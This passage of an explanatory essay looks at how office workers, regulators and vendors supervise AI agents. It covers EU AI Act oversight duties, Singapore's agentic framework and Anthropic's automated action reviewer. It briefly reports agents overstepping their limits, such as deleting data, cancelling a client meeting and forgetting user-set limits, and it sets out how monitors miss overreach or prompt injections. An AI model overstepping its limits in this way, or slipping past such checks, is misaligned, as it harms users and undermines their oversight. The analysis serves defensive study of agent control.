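A help page also doesn't settle who pays when something goes wrong. EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026) reports that the Singaporean agencies told users they may be liable for an agent's actions, depending on the circumstances and the applicable law. Earlier that year, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said that it was "too early" to determine how to assign liability for an agent's errors and that consumer protection laws apply however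 a company provides its service, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*.

### The duty to support AI literacy

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places most of its duties on providers and deployers. Providers develop AI systems, or have them developed, and sell them or put them into use under their own name. Deployers use AI systems under their own authority, as the office manager's employer does. Someone who uses an agent only in her private life is not a deployer. Providers outside the EU, such as American vendors, have to comply if they place their systems on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out.

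Article 4 of the *EU AI Act*, which has applied since February 2025, originally required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, replaced that wording. Companies must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and a new sentence adds that they don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual.

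The duty is therefore weaker but still exists. The European Commission had proposed replacing it with a requirement that the Commission and the member states foster AI literacy. The final text keeps an obligation on companies and also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to meet it. The lawmakers explained in the preamble that strict obligations did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular.

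Under the old wording, an inspector could ask whether staff knew enough, but the test is now whether the company did something to help them learn. Suppose the travel company shows its staff a 20-minute video on how language models work, and afterwards none of them can find a wrong payment in the agent's output. This would have been hard to defend as "sufficient", but it is easier to defend as support. The company must still take account of its staff's technical knowledge and what they use the system for, so giving accountants a course written for programmers might not meet the requirement.

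The duty is also limited to staff and others who operate AI systems on the company's behalf, so a vendor has to support the AI literacy of its own employees but not that of its customers. The office manager can look to her employer for training, but if she buys the same agent for her family's holidays, nobody has a duty under Article 4 to train her.

### Oversight of high-risk systems

The Act's detailed rules on supervision apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. These are either systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or marking exams, or AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts.

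Article 14 is addressed to providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and the overseers must be able to do five things, as appropriate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names
- interpret the output correctly
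- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

These resemble the jobs of an agent's supervisor, but the wording on automation bias requires little. An overseer can be aware that people trust machines too much and still make that mistake. Even after 20 hours of training, the Lahore doctors did worse when they received flawed recommendations.

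Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. If the office manager can see that an agent has wrongly rejected an applicant but needs her director's permission to reverse the decision, she lacks the authority to oversee it, however well trained she is. *EU AI Act Article 4*, a guide written before the amendment, argues that companies can't meet Article 26's requirements without first ensuring basic AI literacy among their staff. If that is right, companies with high-risk systems will have to do more than the softened Article 4 now requires.

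The July 2026 regulation kept the wording of both articles but delayed when they apply. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for systems in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The Commission must also write guidelines on applying Article 26, which may clarify how much training is enough.

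Even then, the rules will not apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Vendors of agents often replace the underlying model, so whether the rules cover an older high-risk agent will often depend on whether regulators treat this as a significant change.

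These rules don't cover the office manager's everyday tasks, such as clearing an inbox or booking a trip, although her agent can spend the company's money and delete its records. If she asks the same agent to rank 80 applicants for a receptionist job, she is using it for recruitment, which is on the list, even if it can only read the applications. The Act sorts systems mainly by their purpose, but much of the harm in the cases of Yue, Lemkin and Crane came from what the agent could change.

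Ranking applicants with a general-purpose agent might create a further problem for her employer. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties, including the design duties in Article 14. The original vendor must then hand over documentation and describe known failures. But the amended text exempts the vendor if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the vendor's terms could therefore leave the travel company with duties it has no technical means of fulfilling. The office manager should ask a lawyer before she uploads any applications.

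| Rule or advice | Who has to act | What they have to do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers | Support their own staff's AI literacy | Now, in the weaker wording of July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Appoint competent, trained overseers with authority | December 2027 or August 2028 |
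| Anthropic's safety page | Cowork users | Limit access, watch the agent and answer for its actions | Now, as the vendor's guidance |

None of the three articles requires a consumer to supervise her agent well, and they entitle her to an agent she can supervise only if it is high-risk. For ordinary private use, only the row on the vendor's guidance applies to her.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for companies. The framework builds on earlier guidelines that Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes as non-binding, so companies can ignore its recommendations, unlike the requirements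 of the AI Act.

IMDA revised its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework assesses risk by what an agent can do, whether its actions can be reversed and how freely it decides. By that standard, the office manager's travel agent deserves attention even though the EU does not count it as high-risk. IMDA recommends restricting an agent's tools and access at the planning stage, before anyone has to supervise it.

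One of the framework's four parts concerns end users. A company should at least tell them what the agent can do, what data it can access and what they are responsible for. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* adds that companies should tell people when they are dealing with an agent and give them a way to reach a human. For example, a traveller who asks an airline's AI agent about a refund should learn from the start that it is an AI, and whom to contact if it refuses.

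People who build agents into their own work need more. Mondaq's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems* distinguishes them from people who only interact with an agent, such as someone asking an HR agent about leave. IMDA suggests that companies train employees to oversee agents and make sure they keep their basic professional skills. Employees need those skills for supervision too. If a new finance assistant never processes a claim by hand because the agent does it, in three years she may be unable to tell when the agent is wrong.

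IMDA acknowledges the limits of supervision more openly than the AI Act does. It concedes that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale, and it is increasingly concerned about automation bias because agents are becoming more capable. It therefore asks companies to require human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the people giving approval are still effective. The May version suggests monitoring how often these people override the agent and how quickly they respond.

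Response times can show that an office manager isn't reading the prompts she approves. A 40-word prompt takes about ten seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so two seconds is too short if that is how long she typically takes. But she might spend 30 seconds on a prompt and still approve a payment to the wrong hotel. Approval and override rates don't show whether her decisions were right either, so an audit also needs some planted errors.

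Singapore may change its guidance again. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said in October 2026 that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks as agents become more autonomous, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

### Whether mandatory oversight can make things worse

Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that rules of this kind work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't do what the policies ask of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that when everyone wrongly assumes that oversight works, requiring it makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies blame the person who was supposed to be watching.

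The testers who approved dangerous commands and the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions support Green's first point. The second is harder to test, but Anthropic's safety page shows how responsibility can shift to the user. If an injected instruction makes Cowork send out a confidential file, Anthropic can point to its advice to monitor for suspicious actions and its statement that the user is responsible. Whatever the legal effect of those passages, a user who followed all the other advice may well feel at fault.

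Green was writing about governments, and people can't opt out of a government's decisions on benefits or prison sentences. The office manager can decline to connect her mailbox, and she bears some of the loss if she chooses badly. But Green's concern applies in full to the 80 applicants for the receptionist's job and the client whose meeting the agent cancelled, because they did not choose her agent.

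The best reply to Green is that a good oversight rule makes the company show that its overseers can do the job. Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively, so simply putting a person in front of a screen is not enough. The Act separately requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, so the overseer is not supposed to be the only protection. IMDA's audits go further and measure the quality of oversight repeatedly.

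Green's proposal is similar. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. He objects to assuming that people can oversee a system without testing whether they can. People can also help in ways other than catching errors. An applicant rejected by the agent can ask a human for an explanation, and someone with authority can reverse the decision even if she would never have spotted the mistake herself.

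The reply is weaker in practice. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch, and it won't apply to any system before December 2027. To enforce it, a regulator would need evidence that few companies collect. Suppose the travel company plants ten qualified applicants among those the agent has rejected, and the office manager restores three of them. The company could no longer honestly describe her review as a safeguard for the other applicants. If it had never run the test, it could truthfully go on saying that a human checks every decision.

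## Moving decisions from the user to the system

An employer whose staff miss most of an agent's errors can train them and can also give them fewer decisions to make. The table lists six ways to do the latter and what each still leaves to the person who set the task.

| Method | What she no longer decides | What she still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the agent's tools and data | Whether each use of an off-limits account is acceptable | What to connect for this task |
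| Have it work on copies | Whether each edit is safe | Whether the finished copy should replace the original |
| Make its actions reversible | Whether an action is right before it happens | Whether to undo it, while she still can |
| Block some actions outright | Whether to allow them | Whether to do them herself |
| Have a model review its actions | Whether each routine action may run | What her request authorizes |
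| Send hard cases to trained staff | Whether to approve what she can't judge | What she wanted, if the trained person asks |

### Limits that don't depend on attention

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, argues in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* that companies should restrict agents' access. A human employee does many different jobs in a week, so very strict limits on her access get in the way of her work. But a company can start a separate copy of an agent for each task and give it only the access that task requires.

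Administrators can set such limits for staff who don't know how to. Since May 2026, administrators on Claude's Enterprise plan have been able to choose which connected services, and which individual tools within them, each group of employees may use, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). An administrator could let the office manager's agent search her mail but not send any. The office manager would still have to explain what she needs, because the administrator may not know that she drafts replies for her director.

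Some products also keep passwords away from the model. Claude Duet, which monitors a user's accounts and works while she is away, opened to a waitlist of US subscribers on 21 October, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) explains that the user types her password into a form that encrypts it and sends it straight to the agent's browser. An injected instruction so can't make the model reveal the password, but the agent can still act in the account once it has logged in. The user also has a new decision to make, because attackers could imitate the form and she has to judge whether a request is genuine. Genuine requests appear only in Claude's own app or website, during a sign-in she started.

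An agent that works on copies doesn't need approval for each edit. On the Enterprise plan, Claude can now move tasks that involve code or files to an isolated environment and return the finished work for review. Anthropic planned to turn this on by default on 16 November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026). The office manager then reviews the finished work once instead of approving forty separate edits. She should ask for a list of changes, because a spreadsheet can look complete even if the agent has dropped a row.

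Software teams can usually return to an earlier version of their code. Office workers can restore a file from the bin, correct an unsent draft or cancel a hotel booking that has free cancellation, but only if they notice the mistake in time. If an agent deletes a folder at six on Friday evening and the system keeps it for 48 hours, the folder is gone before anyone is back at work.

Anthropic blocks different actions in different products. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that Claude in Chrome may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete anything, even with the user's permission. Duet may do all of these if the user approves, but it may never trade securities or move money between bank accounts. Someone who has learned from using Claude in Chrome that Claude can't buy anything would be wrong about Duet.

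Users can add their own blocks. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a deny rule in Claude Code holds in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all other checks. The model that reviews actions will also enforce a limit typed into the conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". But it can lose that limit in a long session, as seems to have happened with Yue's agent.

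Hard cases often go back to the user. After the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to ordinary permission prompts, so the user has to start deciding just when the work has become unusual. This offers little protection if she responds like the people in Yan's experiment, who approved 46% of the overreach that a model had referred to them. A company could send these cases to trained staff instead, but it would have to pay for their time. If 200 employees each produce two hard cases a week and each takes five minutes to review, that is about 33 hours of work a week, nearly a full-time job.

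### Automated review as the default

Many users will get automated review without choosing it. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* that day that the change had taken effect. Users who had already set a different default could keep their setting.

Anthropic at first left the feature optional for Enterprise customers and for people who use Claude through its API or a cloud provider, but planned to make it the default for them within a month. Since version 2.1.283, automated review has been the default mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor, except for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law. The change seems to have come late, since *Claude Code Auto Mode* dates an earlier version, 2.1.280, to 22 September.

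On 22 October Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. This matters more to office staff, few of whom use Claude Code. The Chrome guide already lists automated review as the default in the browser panel that runs Cowork. Anthropic's release notes up to 12 November don't mention the wider rollout, but they don't mention the August change either, so the omission is weak evidence that the rollout didn't happen. Chrome users can see which mode they are in from the menu on the chat box.

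Anthropic describes the reviewer as a separate model that works in two stages. A quick first pass flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower second pass reconsiders what the first flagged. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the actions the agent requests. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It also removes what the tools return so hidden text on a web page can't influence the reviewer directly.

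As a result, the reviewer can't tell where a detail came from. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the agent may have looked up the ID or invented it. A reviewer built this way for office work couldn't tell whether a bank account number came from the supplier's file or from a forged email.

### How good the evidence is

Besides its study of 1,053 testers, Anthropic compared manual approval with automated review in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm that was at least this severe and not explicitly requested appeared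 in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

The comparison was not randomised, since automated review was still optional, and the people who chose it probably did different work. In March Anthropic had warned that automated review was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice kept manual approval for the sessions where a mistake could do the most damage, which would make manual approval look worse even if both methods worked equally well. The manual sessions may also have included commands that nobody reviewed, because many users had written rules that let some commands run without an approval prompt.

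The flagging could distort the result too. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones, perhaps because the automated ones ran longer. Serious harm in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automated ones would come to 63 sessions in each mode, so the two modes would be equally harmful. Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions it flagged. It could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning new users to one mode or the other and checking a sample of all their sessions.

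An earlier, smaller test shows more about how the reviewer fails. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overreached while working for Anthropic employees. The reviewer let through about nine of them, or 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, and it may have changed since Anthropic moved the reviewer to a newer model. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. An office equivalent would be treating a request to "sort out the hotel invoice" as permission to pay it.

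Anthropic also had outsiders attack the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempted prompt injections succeeded against any of three Claude models with automated review. But even without safeguards, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the test provides almost no evidence of how much the reviewer helped. It provides better evidence for OpenAI's reviewer, which cut the success rate of attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

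Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and warns in its documentation that automated review "does not guarantee safety". The Chrome guide advises users to stay close, or consider switching back to manual approval, when the work involves money, messages sent in their name or important files. An office manager who follows that advice will have to watch the agent, or switch back to manual approval, for much of the work she wants it to do.

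### Lee's argument applied to an office

Lee thinks that limiting what agents can access and reviewing their actions before they take effect would keep agents under control. When he tried Claude Code, he often didn't understand the commands it asked him to approve. He grew annoyed with the prompts and gave blanket permission for many common commands. He was more impressed that the agent could reach only the folder it was working in.

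Lee was answering a 2024 paper in which the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned that companies might have to reduce human checks of AI decisions or lose to competitors that did. He replies that organisations already split important decisions into proposal, review and execution, and accept the delay where mistakes are expensive. An agent might one day design a factory in five minutes, but building it would still take months, so a few weeks of review would add little to the total time.

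A bank payment, however, takes seconds, so a five-minute review would take up most of the time spent on it. Reviewing 40 invoices a day would take more than three hours, and a busy company will be tempted to drop the reviews. Lee's argument is strong for rare, large decisions but weaker for the small, frequent ones that office staff hand to agents.

Office agents also work on real accounts. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background* reports that Duet can connect to more than 6,000 services, find unpaid invoices in accounting software, prepare payroll and draw up agreements for signature. Claude can also answer a Gmail message without showing the user the reply first, if she has chosen not to approve each one, according to 9to5Google. An email to a client can't be tested before it is sent, the way a programmer can try new code on a copy of the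 system before customers see it.

A reader of Lee's article objected that a sandbox works only until an agent can break out of it, and that human approval fails if an agent can persuade people to accept its plans. Lee says he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, so he is less worried about such agents. But the objection about approval applies to less capable agents too, because Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands that nobody had tried to make persuasive.

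Most of the evidence for automated review comes from companies that sell it. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, which Gomes and McPeak wrote for the company that makes Cursor, cites approval fatigue to defend a similar feature in Cursor. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions would be stronger evidence if an outside group had chosen and graded the sessions.

### What a model can't settle

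A reviewer that understood every command would still need to know what the user wanted. Anthropic describes an expense agent that finds a company is overspending on software subscriptions. The expense records wouldn't show whether cancelling them is what the director wants or would take away a program the designers need next week. People also discover what they want by looking at a proposal. Lee imagines a chief executive who sees the plan for a factory and realizes she forgot to mention an important goal.

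Automated review can make such misunderstandings more likely, because in Claude Code it also encourages the agent to keep working instead of asking for clarification. The agent still asks when the request clearly requires it to. An office manager who wants to choose her own hotel should therefore tell a similar product to "show me three hotels and let me choose."

A model also can't decide how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic could have used only the reviewer's cautious first pass, which missed 6.6% of the overreach in its test, compared with 17% for both stages together. But the first pass alone also blocked 8.5% of ordinary, harmless actions, compared with 0.4%. Anthropic chose fewer interruptions, which may suit a programmer with good backups better than a payroll clerk. An employer can choose differently for some actions, because a Claude Code rule that requires prompting the user still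 applies when automated review is on.

Finally, someone has to answer for the result. If the agent pays the wrong hotel, the director will want a person to explain why, and Anthropic's terms for Cowork already make the user responsible. An employer that moves a decision into software should therefore name the person who chose the settings. PYMNTS advises companies to set a spending limit for a purchasing agent and monitor whether the agent stays within it. Only someone with authority over the money can set that limit.

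### Matching the user's role to her training

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* separates what an agent's tools allow it to do from how much it does without involving its user. An agent that has only a calculator can run all day unsupervised, while one with many powerful tools can be built to consult its user before acting. The essay describes the work that suits each of its five user roles. The last column of the table applies the evidence on how untrained people supervise, and is not from the essay.

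| User's role | Work it suits | When an untrained user can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: plans the work and asks for help | High-stakes work that needs expertise | When she could do the work without the agent |
| Collaborator: shares the work and can take over | Tasks the agent does unreliably, or that she wants to learn | When both work on copies |
| Consultant: gives preferences and feedback | Long tasks that depend on what she knows or prefers | When nothing takes effect until she has seen it |
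| Approver: answers when the agent is stuck or needs consent | Many low-stakes decisions | When prompts are rare and concern things she knows |
| Observer: has only a log and an off-switch | Closed environments with no outside effects | When the environment really is closed |

Giving an untrained user more control doesn't make up for missing expertise. The essay recommends the operator's role for high-stakes work because an expert will make the decisions. If the office manager doesn't understand payroll, she can't supervise a payroll agent safely in any of the five roles, so someone else has to make the payroll decisions.

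The essay also proposes certificates, issued by an outside body, that would cap an agent's level of autonomy. The developer would have to renew a certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed. An employer could keep a similar record for its staff. For example, the employer might let the office manager approve payments of up to €500 to existing suppliers after she has caught enough planted errors in a test, and retest her when the agent gets access to a new system.

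Suppose she first wants a memo telling staff about new travel rules. The agent gets copies of the old policy and the director's notes but can't send anything. It can write and revise without permission prompts, because the worst it can produce is a bad draft. She acts as a consultant, answering its questions about tone and which rules matter most. She then checks each rule against the director's notes and sends the memo herself. This takes no training in how agents work. If the memo says what the company owes an employee injured on a trip, she should show that paragraph to a lawyer.

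A hotel sends an invoice for €4,800 after a staff meeting. The agent can read the invoice and the original order and prepare a payment, but it can't release the money. Ordinary software checks that nobody has already paid the invoice, that the amount matches the order, and that the bank account is the one on file. All three checks pass, but the company should pay only €4,320, because the projector broke on the first morning and the hotel manager promised the office manager 10% off over the phone. No one else at the company knows about the discount.

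She therefore confirms the amount, and a colleague in finance approves the payment because it is above her limit. If the bank details had changed, he would call the hotel on a number the company already had, since a forged invoice could list a false phone number. The company sends its payments in one batch at five o'clock, which leaves a few hours to cancel a mistaken payment.

A business owner using Duet would approve each purchase, and the agent would pay with a virtual card, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet*. The agent can also issue refunds, which send money out, so she should check whether it asks for her approval before issuing one.

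Agents need the tightest limits on changing staff records. Suppose the company gets an email in an employee's name requesting that his salary be paid into a new account. Neither the office manager nor a model can tell from the message whether he wrote it. The office manager's agent should not have permission to edit personnel records. It can fill in a change request, and a trained member of the HR team can check with the employee before making the change.

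A reorganisation that gives 60 people new job titles is a better task for an agent, but HR staff should still run it. The agent edits a copy of the records that leaves out salaries and sick leave, and separate software lists every difference between the copy and the original. The list should contain only the 60 changed titles. An HR specialist checks them against the director's decision, saves the old records and applies the changes. She can restore a wrong title in a minute, but restoring the file would not help if the agent had sent sick-leave notes to the wrong person, so the agent should not be able to read them.
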